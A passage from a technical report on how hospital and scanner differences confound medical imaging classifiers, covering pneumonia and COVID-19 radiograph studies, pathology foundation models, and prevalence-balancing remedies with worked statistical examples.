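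A rough model can show whether an offset of the expected size would account for the joint network's results. The model assumes that the log of the likelihood ratio follows a normal distribution, with the same spread for diseased and healthy images and the same distributions at both hospitals. The spread is set to give a within-site AUC of 0.786, the joint network's average over same-site pairs. Adding the offsets of −0.65 and −4.41 then gives a pooled AUC of about 0.93, almost exactly what Zech and colleagues measured.

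The same rough model fits another of their results. To imitate a screening programme, they set each threshold so that the network would catch 95% of the pneumonia in a given test set, then measured specificity, the share of images without pneumonia that it correctly left unflagged. When each hospital had its own threshold, the joint network's specificity was 45.1% on Mount Sinai images and 23.4% on NIH images. On the pooled images it was 70.6%, close to the 73% that the rough model gives.

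It also suggests that if both hospitals used the pooled threshold, nearly all the missed pneumonia would be at the NIH, where the network would miss about 58% of cases. At Mount Sinai it would miss almost none, but it would flag 98% of the patients without pneumonia. These figures assume normal distributions and could be fairly inaccurate. Still, they show how a classifier with 95% sensitivity and 71% specificity overall could be of little use at either hospital.

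*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), which uses the same decomposition, notes that a pooled AUC of 1 requires every component to be 1. A lower pooled AUC, even one of 0.931, does not guarantee that every component is as high.

Within-site AUC can still reflect confounding, because a hospital is rarely uniform. Among Mount Sinai's portable scans, the odds of pneumonia were about 1.4 times as high on the inpatient wards as in the emergency department, so a network trained only on Mount Sinai images could still reduce its training loss somewhat by adding an offset for the department. If a site means a hospital system, within-site AUC removes the effect of the hospital system but not that of the scanner or ward.

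### What the offset does at a new hospital

The model has no offset specific to a new hospital, so it gives that hospital's images whatever offset their signature triggers, perhaps one close to that of the training site they most resemble.

If every image at the new hospital receives the same offset, the order of the scores and the AUC there don't change, but the probabilities can be badly wrong. To move a score from one prevalence to another, Kina and Petersen multiply its odds by the ratio of the odds of the two prevalences. Suppose 10% of images at a hospital show pneumonia, and a patient there has a true probability of 50% of having it. If the hospital's images look like Mount Sinai's to the network, it will output 82%. If they look like the NIH's, it will output 10%. A threshold chosen at the training hospitals would then flag far too many patients or far too few.

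A network trained at one hospital has the same problem, because its predictions reflect that hospital's prevalence even when it is used elsewhere. Zech and colleagues plotted predicted against observed rates of pneumonia, where the slope should be near 1 if the two agree. The slope was 0.047 for the network trained at Mount Sinai and tested on NIH images, and 10.4 for the network trained at NIH and tested on Mount Sinai images. If the offset is the same for every image from a hospital, it is fairly easy to correct once the hospital knows its own prevalence, because the same adjustment applies to every score.

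The damage is greater if the offset varies from image to image. Suppose a hospital assigns patients at random to two scanners, and the network treats images from the first as if they came from Mount Sinai and images from the second as if they came from the NIH. A healthy patient from the first scanner will then usually score higher than a diseased patient from the second. In the rough model used above, the AUC at this hospital would fall from 0.79 to about 0.66, even though the network recognises pneumonia as well as before. Repairing the ranking would require a different correction for each scanner's scores.

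If the hospital sends its sickest patients to the first scanner, the offset is positively correlated with disease and the AUC could rise. The effect on ranking therefore depends on how the hospital assigns patients to scanners, which the network's developers are unlikely to know.

A network's AUC can fall from the pooled test to a new hospital even if it ranks patients there as well as it does within each training hospital. An external test at a single hospital contains no cross-site pairs, so the network loses the advantage that the offset gave it on the pooled test. It is therefore fairer to compare the external AUC with the within-site AUCs than with the pooled AUC. The joint network's AUC of 0.815 at Indiana, for example, is well below its pooled 0.931 but no lower than its AUC within either training hospital.

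### Complete confounding

As two sites' prevalences move towards 0% and 100%, the difference between their offsets grows without limit. Confounding is complete when one site supplies only diseased images and the other only healthy ones. The difference is then infinite, and a rule that predicts disease from site alone has an AUC of 1. Every pair of one diseased and one healthy image comes from two different sites, so no within-site AUC can be calculated, and a test on held-back images from the same sites cannot reveal that a model relies on site.

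The likelihood ratio can't be estimated either, because that requires diseased and healthy images from the same site, and no site has both. If all the diseased images come from hospital A and all the healthy ones from hospital B, a network that detects damaged lungs and a network that detects A's scanner can fit the data equally well. Their cross-entropy loss would then be the same, and more images from the same two sources would not help. To tell disease from site, researchers need either different data or an assumption from outside the data, for example that the corners of a radiograph contain no information about pneumonia.

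In 2020, many researchers tried to detect COVID-19 from chest radiographs. Few images of infected patients were available, so they took those from one source and added images of uninfected patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical dataset of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Its 408 COVID-19 radiographs came from a public collection of figures in scientific publications and images from websites. Its negative images came from the NIH collection, whose latest radiographs date from 2015, so none could have shown the disease.

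The networks did well on held-out images from the sources they were trained on, but lost half of their predictive performance on images from two Spanish collections. Simpler models, including a logistic regression on features from a network trained on everyday photographs, lost as much, so the size of the networks did not cause the drop.

Performance remained poor even when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because a difference in how visible the disease was could also have explained the poor performance. Published figures tend to show striking cases, whereas the Spanish patients were labelled by laboratory test and might have had normal-looking lungs.

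DeGrave and colleagues had expected the Spanish images to make a better training set, since both collections came from the same region and the same research team published them. But networks trained on them also did well internally and poorly on the other dataset. In hindsight this is not surprising, because the two sources were more alike but still completely confounded with disease status. All 1,596 positive images came from one collection, which covered several hospitals, and all the negative images came from the other, PadChest, which covered a single hospital in an earlier period.

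To see what the networks were using, the researchers swapped the left–right markers between a positive and a negative radiograph. The swap lowered the positive image's log-odds of COVID-19 by 5.63, dividing the odds by about 280, and raised the negative image's by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive collection, raised the log-odds by 6.57. These tests used individual images, so the exact sizes of the effects may not be typical, but they do show an offset that depends on a detail of the image. Such an offset can vary between patients at a new hospital and spoil the ranking.

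The networks may have learned something about the disease too. DeGrave and colleagues trained a separate pair of networks to make negative radiographs look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks changed the opacity of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, along with the markers and the image borders. Signs of COVID-19 were therefore present in the data, but nothing in the training made them more useful than the other differences between the collections.

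*Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) reports a similar loss of performance, with an AUC of 0.96 on test images from the same source as the training images and 0.63 on images from an unseen source. Several earlier studies in its comparison had reported accuracies of 96% or more, all on test images from the sources used for training.

The usual remedies for confounding by site fail when one hospital contributes only diseased images and the other only healthy ones. Resampling cannot equalise prevalence, because neither hospital has both kinds of image to sample. DeGrave and colleagues point out that domain adaptation, a family of methods that train a model to ignore the source of an image, cannot work either. When source and disease coincide perfectly, a representation with no trace of the source could not separate the diseased training images from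 the healthy ones. Joseph Janizek, one of the researchers, told the Allen School (2021), their department at the University of Washington, that methods which work on weaker associations fail when the association is perfect.

The remaining option is to collect diseased and healthy images from the same places and process them in the same way. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* gives some evidence that this helps. It used networks that each respond to a single irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast, to test whether that property alone could separate positive from negative images. Sharpness and contrast each could in COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither could in three collections curated by medical professionals, one from a single site and two from many institutions. One of the three was the Spanish COVID-19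 collection that DeGrave and colleagues had combined with PadChest, which suggests that the problem came from combining the two rather than from the Spanish collection itself.

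## Experiments showing that trained classifiers use the site

When disease prevalence differs between hospitals, using the site lowers a network's training loss, but the network might not use it, for instance because it learns the signs of disease first. Researchers can test this by changing how well the site predicts disease, holding other things constant, and checking whether the network's results change too.

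### Moving the pneumonia from one hospital to the other

Zech and colleagues trained a network on each of their five engineered cohorts, then tested it on held-back patients from the same two hospitals and on the Indiana images. Every cohort had an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%, and the cohorts differed only in how the cases were split between Mount Sinai and the NIH. The researchers kept pneumonia equally common in men and women so that sex could not act as a further clue.

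The table gives their results, with 95% confidence intervals. This report adds the site-only column, calculated by applying the formula ½(1 + *a* − *b*) to each cohort.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai / NIH | Site-only AUC (calculated) | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 (0.885–0.914) | 0.641 (0.552–0.730) |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 (0.839–0.882) | 0.650 (0.548–0.752) |
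| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 (0.707–0.772) | 0.732 (0.645–0.819) |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 (0.778–0.836) | 0.703 (0.616–0.790) |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 (0.826–0.871) | 0.683 (0.591–0.775) |

The internal AUC was lowest when the hospitals had equal prevalence and rose when either had a higher prevalence than the other. All four increases were statistically significant (P ≤ 0.002).

The AUC rose both when most of the pneumonia was at Mount Sinai and when most of it was at the NIH. Mount Sinai's patients were probably sicker, so noticing which patient looks more ill would help the network rank cross-site pairs in the first case but would put them in the wrong order in the second. The rise in both cases is hard to explain unless the network had learned which hospital had more pneumonia and scored the images accordingly.

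The rise was larger when Mount Sinai had the higher prevalence, although the site-only AUC is the same either way. The reason seems to be that pneumonia was easier to rank above healthy cases at Mount Sinai. In the two most unequal cohorts, about 52% of all diseased–healthy pairs match a diseased patient from the high-prevalence hospital with a healthy one from the other. If the network ordered all of these pairs correctly, it would need a within-site AUC of about 0.80 to reach 0.899 overall when Mount Sinai had the higher prevalence, and about 0.69 to reach 0.849 when the NIH did. The network trained on the full, naturally pooled data had AUCs of 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. The engineered networks could therefore have reached their high internal AUCs without being any better at recognising pneumonia than the naturally pooled one.

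### Whether the networks did worse at Indiana

At Indiana, the balanced network had the highest AUC of the five, and the AUC fell as the imbalance grew in either direction. A random ordering of the five AUCs would produce this pattern one time in twenty.

That is suggestive, but Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap heavily. The largest difference, between 0.732 and 0.641, is about 1.4 standard errors if the two estimates are treated as independent. Both networks scored the same images, so a paired test would probably be more sensitive, but Zech and colleagues only report tests comparing each network's internal AUC with its Indiana AUC. For the cohort with nearly all its pneumonia at Mount Sinai, this gap is 0.258. Most of it comes from the internal AUC, which is 0.160 higher than for the balanced cohort, while the Indiana AUC is 0.091 lower.

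Even if the loss at Indiana is real, a site offset may not be the whole cause. The offset could lower the AUC there only if it varied between images. The unbalanced networks may also have learned less about pneumonia in general. In the most unequal cohorts, 99% of the cases came from one hospital, so the network learned the disease almost entirely from images made with that hospital's scanners and labelled by its rule. A network trained this way might do worse elsewhere even if it did not use the site.

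Among the networks trained on the natural data, the AUC at Indiana was 0.725 (0.644–0.807) for the one trained on NIH images, 0.756 (0.674–0.838) for the one trained on Mount Sinai images, and 0.815 (0.745–0.885) for the one trained on both. The pooled network had the highest estimated AUC at Indiana of any network in the study, even though prevalence differed 28-fold between its two training hospitals.

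The likely reason is the amount of data. The natural collections contain 15,868 images with pneumonia, whereas 5% of 20,000 patients is only 1,000 cases, before any are set aside for tuning and testing. The engineered cohorts show that imbalance may lower performance when the amount of data is fixed, but pooling collections usually also adds data. Zech and colleagues did not train a balanced network on a comparable number of images, which would have shown how much better than 0.815 the pooled network could have been.

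The best network was also not good enough for screening. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of the pneumonia cases at Indiana, it correctly cleared 23.0% of the patients without pneumonia, compared with 18.2% for the NIH network and 9.0% for the Mount Sinai network. These figures are also fragile, because catching at least 95% of 39 cases means catching 38, so the threshold depends on the score of a single image, the pneumonia case that the network ranked second lowest.

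The experiment shows that an internal test can overstate a network's performance because the network uses the site. It is much less certain whether using the site also makes the network perform worse at a new hospital.

### Adding a second hospital's images

Compton and colleagues instead asked whether a model works well at the hospitals that supplied its training data. Worst-group accuracy fell in 47 of the 108 comparisons when they added a second hospital's images to the training data, even though that hospital was one of the two used for testing, which should have favoured adding its images.

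Extra images help a network whatever their source, so the researchers randomly cut the two-hospital training set to the size of the original one and repeated the comparison. Worst-group accuracy then fell in 51% of comparisons. The larger training set had apparently masked some of the harm.

Compton and colleagues tested whether the networks were using the hospital by dividing the test images according to whether a rule based only on the hospital would classify them correctly. For effusion in CheXpert and PadChest, for example, the rule labels every CheXpert image diseased and every PadChest image healthy, so it is right only for CheXpert's diseased patients and PadChest's healthy ones. A network that starts using the hospital should improve on the images the rule classifies correctly and get worse on the others. Both changes occurred in 37 of the 47 comparisons where worst-group accuracy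 fell. In 44 of those 47 comparisons, and in 92 of all 108, the worst group was one that the rule misclassifies.

The count of 47 could understate how often networks relied on the site, because networks in the other 61 comparisons may have relied on it too. If the base hospital has few diseased images, the extra cases may help its network so much that it improves overall even while relying on the site.

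Adding a hospital almost always improved worst-group accuracy for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, but seldom did for pneumonia, where it often caused large drops. Differences in prevalence do not explain the contrast, because prevalence varies more across the four collections for cardiomegaly (nearly sevenfold) than for pneumonia (fivefold).

Compton and colleagues suggest that networks rely less on the hospital for cardiomegaly than for pneumonia because cardiomegaly is easier to see. Median worst-group accuracy was 0.36 for cardiomegaly and 0.16 for pneumonia. Their explanation is consistent with Bayes' theorem, by which the site matters most when the image leaves doubt. They also mention that hospitals may label the same disease differently, which is a serious alternative explanation for the pneumonia result. Different groups' pneumonia labels for the same NIH images barely agree, so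 adding NIH images may have trained the network on a different definition of pneumonia.

For most diseases, the lower the prevalence at the added hospital relative to the original one, the worse the change in worst-group accuracy. A linear regression on the logarithm of the ratio of the two prevalences, with a separate line for each label, produced predictions that had a correlation of 0.57 with the actual changes. But the nine lines have 18 fitted parameters, and if the researchers fitted and tested them on the same 108 results, random data would give a correlation of about 0.4.

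The results for each added collection also fit the prevalence ratio only loosely. Adding NIH images lowered worst-group accuracy in 16 of 27 comparisons, PadChest in 12, CheXpert in 10 and MIMIC-CXR in 9. But PadChest has the lowest prevalence for five of the seven specific findings, so something else about the NIH images, perhaps their labels, probably contributed to the drops in accuracy.

### Could lower scores everywhere explain the drop?

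The link with the prevalence ratio is hard to explain by site confounding alone. Pooling MIMIC-CXR with the NIH data creates the same correlation between hospital and disease regardless of which dataset researchers treat as the added one, so if that correlation alone caused the harm, the order should not matter.

The order does affect how the average prevalence changes. Adding a low-prevalence hospital lowers the prevalence of the whole training set, so even a network that cannot tell hospitals apart will learn to give lower scores. If the threshold stays at 50%, the usual choice for a network with two outputs, the network will miss more disease. Randomly cutting the pooled data to the original size does not remove this effect, because it leaves the average prevalence unchanged.

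This effect can be estimated for pneumonia in MIMIC-CXR and NIH images. A well-calibrated network gives a probability above 50% only if the evidence in the image outweighs the odds against disease. The table shows the likelihood ratio an image needs to pass 50%, based on the prevalences and dataset sizes that Compton and colleagues report.

| Network | MIMIC-CXR image | NIH image |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on MIMIC-CXR only | 13.7 | 13.7 |
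| Trained on both, cannot recognise the site | 18.7 | 18.7 |
| Trained on both, fully uses the site | 13.7 | 75.3 |

For a diseased NIH patient, the general drop in scores raises the bar from 13.7 to 18.7, and recognising the site raises it further, to 75.3. In log-odds, the general drop accounts for about a fifth of the total change. Its share is larger when the added collection is large relative to the original, and reaches nearly two fifths when the NIH is added to PadChest. The objection therefore has some force, but if a network fully used the site, that would cause most of its loss of sensitivity at the NIH.

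The pattern across groups is also evidence against the objection. A general drop in scores makes a network miss more disease and correctly classify more healthy patients at both hospitals. This could still look like use of the site if scores at the low-prevalence hospital lay closer to the threshold, because both changes would then be larger there. But the worst group would then normally be the diseased patients at the other hospital, whom a site-only rule gets right. In at least 34 of the 47 comparisons, accuracy changes as expected from use of the site and the worst group is one that the site-only rule gets wrong, a combination that a general drop cannot easily produce.

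The engineered cohorts avoid the problem because Zech and colleagues held overall prevalence at 5% and the AUC does not depend on a threshold. These cohorts and the group pattern together make it likely that many of the two-hospital networks used the site.

Worst-group accuracy does not show whether those networks became worse at telling diseased patients from healthy ones. The last row of the table describes a network that has learned the correct offset for each hospital and may rank the patients within each as well as before. It misses most pneumonia at the NIH because a threshold of 50% is far too high where only 1.31% of images carry the label. A separate threshold for each hospital would fix this. Worst-group accuracy does detect such failures, which matter to patients if nobody adjusts the threshold. Compton and colleagues also chose when to stop training each network by its macro-F1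 score, which is averaged over the two classes without regard to hospital, and they acknowledge that choosing by worst-group accuracy might have given better results.

### Errors from the same hospital in tumour slides

In pathology, developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on many unlabelled slides. The model turns each patch of a slide into an embedding, a list of numbers, and developers train only a small classifier on these embeddings. Whether the classifier relies on the site then depends partly on which patches the foundation model gives similar embeddings.

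de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, traced individual errors back to the images responsible. They took 2,000 patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas, covering five cancers and five medical centres, and computed embeddings with ten foundation models. They then identified the cancer in each patch by a majority vote among the most similar patches in the training data. When such a vote goes wrong, the culprits are known exactly: they are the neighbours that belong to the wrong class.

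All five centres had supplied patches for breast and colon cancer, so if the centre made no difference, a fifth of these misleading neighbours would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. The share was higher for all ten models. It was highest for Phikon-v2, where more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre.

The errors arose because the embeddings placed patches from the same centre close together, whatever the tissue. In the pneumonia studies, by contrast, classifiers could gain accuracy from differences in prevalence between sites. Here the researchers drew the same number of slides for every available combination of cancer and centre, so for breast and colon cancer the centre did not predict the label.

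This is clear evidence that the centre affects which images influence a prediction, but weaker evidence that it causes the errors. If most of a patch's near neighbours come from the same centre as the patch, so will most of the misleading neighbours and most of the helpful ones. A more direct test would be to remove same-centre patches from the vote and count how many errors disappear.

A classifier that learns how to weight the numbers in the embedding might ignore those that encode the centre. De Jong and colleagues tested this with logistic regression, which tended to misclassify the same patches for which the vote had made centre-related errors. This suggests that the classifier may also rely on the centre, although some patches may be hard for any method.

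De Jong and colleagues introduced a robustness index to compare models. They counted how many of each patch's 50 nearest neighbours had the same cancer and how many came from the same centre, then divided the first total by the second. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) built PathoROB, a benchmark covering 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. They found robustness shortcomings in all 20 foundation models they tested, and report that poor robustness can cause serious diagnostic errors in classifiers built on these models. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that the models' PathoROB scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and that models trained on more data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.692.

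PathoROB's scores cannot be compared with the earlier ones, although both are called a robustness index. PathoROB's index counts only neighbours with the same biology from a different centre and neighbours with different biology from the same centre. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) points out that many images have neither kind nearby, and that the index silently leaves these images out. In one of the benchmark's datasets, lymph node images from the Camelyon collection, only 10–46% of images counted, depending on the model.

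Grisi and colleagues instead measured whether each image's embedding was closer to the nearest images with the same biology from other centres than to the nearest images with different biology from its own centre. On the Camelyon images, a simple classifier could identify the centre from any of the 20 models' embeddings with a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over classes) of at least 91%. The typical image was closer to its biological match in 13 models and to its neighbour from the same centre in the other seven. Grisi and colleagues also report that classifiers built on models with a larger margin in favour of the biological match lost less accuracy when the training data encouraged a shortcut. Classifiers can therefore differ in how much they rely on the centre even when it is easy to identify from all the models' embeddings.

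Much of the centre's effect may come from its scanner. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026), the Phikon-v2 embeddings of Camelyon images from five Dutch centres cluster by scanner model. Images from the three centres that used the same model form one cluster, and images from the two centres with other scanners each form their own.

### Raising the correlation step by step

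In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) ran the closest equivalent in pathology to the experiments with engineered pneumonia cohorts. They used four datasets of slides of skin, breast and lung tumours and of lymph nodes, each with two centres and two classes. Keeping the number of training slides fixed, they raised the association between centre and class in five steps, measured by Cramér's V, which is 0 when centre and class are unrelated and 1 when they are completely confounded. If both centres and both classes contribute equally, V is the difference in prevalence between the centres, so V = 0.5 could mean a prevalence of 75% at one and 25% at the other. V is lower for rare diseases, and reaches only about 0.22 in the most unequal pneumonia cohorts.

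Centre and class were always unrelated in the test slides, so relying on the centre lowered performance. The test slides came from the same centres as the training slides, so unfamiliar scanners could not have caused the drop. In the pneumonia experiment, by contrast, relying on the centre improved performance on the internal test because that test had the same imbalance as the training data.

Carretero and colleagues trained classifiers on the embeddings of six foundation models, repeating each setting with ten random samples of training slides in each of five data splits. Balanced accuracy generally fell as the association grew, by an amount that depended strongly on the foundation model. For breast cancer, balanced accuracy averaged over the whole range of V was 86–91% with CONCH and KEEP, two models trained on images together with text, and 59–67% with the other four. These averages combine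 skill at the task with resistance to the shortcut, but CONCH and KEEP also held up notably well for breast cancer at high values of V.

Virchow2 was one of the four weaker models for breast cancer, although it had tied with CONCH for the best typical margin in the Camelyon comparison by Grisi and colleagues. The two results do not contradict each other, because the tissues and tasks differ, but they suggest that a score for how a model arranges its embeddings is only a rough guide to how much a classifier built on it will rely on the site.

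The fall in accuracy may also overstate how much the classifier relies on site when V is close to 1. As V approaches 1, the training set contains fewer slides of one class from each centre, and at V = 1 it contains none. A classifier could then fail on those slides partly because it has never seen that kind of tumour prepared in that laboratory. The breast cancer set is also small, with 204 slides, only 39 of them from the rarer class, and holding the training size constant at every level of V reduces the number available further.

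## Balancing prevalence within sites

If developers equalise prevalence across the sites in the training data, a network can no longer lower its loss by recognising the hospital. This remedy, called prevalence balancing, requires only the site and label of each training image. It usually helps, but a network trained on balanced data can still give scores that depend on the site.

### Three procedures

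Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 10,000 images, and disease prevalence is 20% at A and 2% at B. A then has 2,000 diseased and 8,000 healthy images, and B has 200 diseased and 9,800 healthy. The odds of disease are 12.25 times as high at A as at B, and a rule that scores images by hospital alone has an AUC of 0.73.

Undersampling discards randomly chosen healthy images from B until its prevalence is also 20%. B keeps its 200 diseased images and 800 healthy ones, so it shrinks to 1,000. In general, the low-prevalence site keeps a share of its images equal to the ratio of the two prevalences, which can be very small. To match the pneumonia prevalence at Mount Sinai, the NIH collection would have to shrink from 112,120 images to about 4,000.

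Reweighting keeps every image but multiplies its loss by *p*(*y*)/*p*(*y*|*s*), where *p*(*y*) is the share of all pooled images with label *y* and *p*(*y*|*s*) is the share at the image's own site. Puli, Zhang and colleagues show in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) that this weight makes the label independent of a nuisance, their term for a factor whose relationship with the label may change between datasets. In the example, pooled prevalence is 11%, which gives the weights in the table below.

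The last procedure changes the batches, the small groups of images from which a network learns at each step. A sampler draws the same number of images from each combination of site and class, for example 32 from each of the four groups in a batch of 128. Prevalence within each batch is then 50% for both hospitals. Since B has only 200 diseased images, the sampler must repeat them often.

| Group | Images | Weight | Images × weight | Average appearances in 20,000 equal-batch draws |
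|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, diseased | 2,000 | 0.11/0.20 = 0.55 | 1,100 | 2.5 |
| A, healthy | 8,000 | 0.89/0.80 = 1.11 | 8,900 | 0.63 |
| B, diseased | 200 | 0.11/0.02 = 5.5 | 1,100 | 25 |
| B, healthy | 9,800 | 0.89/0.98 = 0.91 | 8,900 | 0.51 |

After reweighting, each hospital's images count as 1,100 diseased and 8,900 healthy, a prevalence of 11%. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) treats all such procedures as versions of one operation, joint balancing, which makes the label independent of the site without changing the images within each group.

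The procedures leave overall prevalences of 20%, 11% and 50%, all far above the true 2% at B. A network trained on balanced data will therefore overestimate the probability of disease at B until someone rescales its scores.

### Balancing only the sites or only the classes

Developers sometimes stratify by site, so that every batch contains the same number of images from each hospital. This prevents a large hospital from dominating the training, but it does not remove confounding, because each hospital keeps its own prevalence. If a batch has 64 images from each hospital, about 13 from A and about one from B show disease, and the odds of disease are still 12.25 times as high at A as at B. Because the hospitals in this example are the same size, stratifying by site changes almost nothing.

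Balancing only the classes also leaves disease associated with hospital. If developers weight the images so that diseased and healthy ones count equally overall, prevalence becomes 67% at A and 14% at B. The ratio of the odds is still 12.25, because the weights multiply the odds at both hospitals by the same factor. Schrouff and colleagues point out that balancing groups alone or classes alone is popular and can help with other problems, such as a group with too few examples, but does not make group and class independent.

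### Results on chest radiographs

Compton and colleagues repeated their 108 comparisons with balanced data. For each pair of hospitals, they discarded images, usually healthy ones, from the hospital with the lower prevalence until the two prevalences matched.

Balancing raised worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 settings where ordinary pooling had lowered it. However, a network trained on the balanced pair beat one trained on the original hospital alone in only 33 of those 45 settings, so leaving out the second hospital was still the better choice in 14 of the 47. Balancing was much less reliable where ordinary pooling had already helped, lowering worst-group accuracy in 26 of those 61 settings.

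The proportions that Compton and colleagues report imply that adding a second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 21 of the 108 settings with balancing, compared with 47 without it. The count fell from 16 to 6 when the added collection was the NIH's, from 12 to 4 for PadChest and from 9 to 3 for MIMIC-CXR, but only from 10 to 8 for CheXpert. Differences in prevalence can't explain why CheXpert improved less. When the added collection has the higher prevalence, balancing discards images from the original hospital instead, but this happens in 19 of the 27 MIMIC-CXR settings, almost as many as the 20 of 27 for CheXpert.

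Balancing helped most when the two hospitals' prevalences were far apart, whichever hospital had the higher one, as expected from the formula for the site offset. Predictions from a linear model based on the size of the gap, with a separate line for each label, had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes. Random data could give a correlation of about 0.4, as with the earlier regression.

Some of the improvement may be unrelated to the site, because discarding healthy images raises the overall prevalence and therefore raises scores at every site. In the example with hospitals A and B, a network that fully uses the site classifies an image from B as diseased only if its likelihood ratio exceeds 49, and balancing lowers this threshold to 4. But balancing would also lower the threshold for a network that could not recognise the site, from 8.1 to 4. In log-odds, this general rise in scores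 accounts for 28% of the change at B. Worst-group accuracy alone can't separate this rise from the site-related improvement.

### The cost of lost data

Undersampling in the example removes 9,000 of the 20,000 images, all of them healthy. This limits the damage, because the 2,200 diseased images are scarcer. But the network is trained on less of the variation among healthy chests, especially those from B, which now supplies only one image in eleven.

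To measure the effect of the data lost in balancing, Compton and colleagues cut the balanced and unbalanced training sets to the size of the original hospital's set and compared them again. Balancing then lowered worst-group accuracy in 16% of settings, compared with 27% when it also reduced the amount of data. Lost data therefore seems to explain a good part of the harm, but not all. Some of the 16% may be due to chance, since each configuration had only three training runs, and measured accuracy could rise or fall slightly even where balancing makes little difference.

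Zech and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping their cohorts the same size, but developers with a fixed archive can usually balance prevalence only by discarding images or weighting some more heavily than others.

Reweighting discards no images, but it can make estimates noisier and more sensitive to labeling errors. In the example, the 200 diseased images from B carry half the total weight on diseased images. A standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², gives 727 for the 2,200 diseased images, so an average over them is about as noisy as one over 727 equally weighted images. Each labeling mistake among the 200 also counts ten times as much as one among A's diseased images. Compton and colleagues did not test reweighting, and they acknowledge that it might have led to different results.

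### Why balanced data can still produce a site-dependent predictor

Balancing makes the label independent of the site when we consider those two alone. It doesn't follow that they are independent once we have also seen the image, and a classifier always sees the image. Puli and colleagues show the difference with a small example. The label *y*, the nuisance *z* and two measured features are normally distributed, with the second number in each bracket read as a variance:

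*y* ~ N(0, 1), *z* ~ N(*a*·*y*, 0.5), *x*₁ ~ N(*y* − *z*, 1.5), *x*₂ ~ N(*y* + *z*, 0.5).

The number *a* sets how strongly the nuisance depends on the label, and it may differ between training and use. As a rough example, let the label *y* be the amount of fluid in a lung and the nuisance *z* be an exposure setting. One feature rises with both, while the other rises with fluid and falls with exposure.

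In the simplest balanced case, *a* is 0, so the label and the nuisance are independent. The variances of *x*₁ and *x*₂ are then 3 and 2, their covariance is 0.5, and each has a covariance of 1 with *y*. The best predictor of *y* is

0.261·*x*₁ + 0.435·*x*₂.

Substituting the definitions of *x*₁ and *x*₂ gives 0.696·*y* + 0.174·*z* plus noise, so the predictor still depends on the nuisance *z*, even though *z* by itself carries no information about the label. The nuisance would cancel only if both features had the same weight, but *x*₁ is the noisier measurement, and weighting it as heavily as *x*₂ would add more noise than it removed. As long as *z* is unrelated to *y*, it is only another source of noise, and the best predictor retains some of it.

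Problems arise when *z* becomes related to *y* again. The table gives the average squared error of several predictors, calculated from the definitions above. Always guessing the mean of *y* gives an error of 1.

| Predictor | *a* = 1 | *a* = 0 | *a* = −1 | *a* = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at *a* = 1, without balancing | 0.179 | 0.385 | 0.779 | 3.10 |
| Trained on balanced data | 0.229 | 0.304 | 0.440 | 1.21 |
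| Uses only *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Uses *x*₁, *x*₂ and the exact value of *z* | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.273 |

Balancing makes the predictor much less sensitive to the nuisance, but at *a* = −4 the predictor still does worse than guessing the mean. The contributions of *z* cancel in the sum *x*₁ + *x*₂, so a predictor built on the sum has the same error at every value of *a*. When *a* is 0, its error is slightly higher than that of the balanced predictor because it ignores the nuisance. Puli and colleagues call such a quantity an uncorrelating representation and prove that, for any member of this family of distributions, a predictor built on one never does worse than predicting without the features. They measure performance by likelihood rather than squared error. Balancing alone does not find the representation, so their training method adds a further constraint.

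Setting *a* = −4 is extreme, because it gives the label and the nuisance a correlation of −0.98. At *a* = −1, the balanced predictor is worse than the safe one but far better than guessing. The size of the failure also depends on how the data were balanced. Reweighting data collected at *a* = 1 would leave *z* with a wider spread, so using *z* in the prediction would add more error, and its weight would fall from 0.174 to 0.085.

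In the last row of the table, the predictor can determine the nuisance exactly and subtract it from both features, so its error no longer depends on *a*. Consistent with this, Puli and colleagues show that ordinary training on balanced data gives the best worst-case performance if the nuisance adds no information about the label once all the features are known, provided that the nuisance's relationship with the label can vary widely enough. The hospital itself is close to this favourable case, since networks identify it from a radiograph almost perfectly. A network could use the hospital's identity to interpret the rest of the image, for instance by allowing for a scanner that makes every lung look whiter.

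Nuisance variables that can be only partly inferred from the image are more dangerous. Exposure settings and positioning are probably examples, as is the hospital once developers have cropped and normalised the images enough to make it hard, but not impossible, to identify. Partly hiding the site could therefore make balancing less effective.

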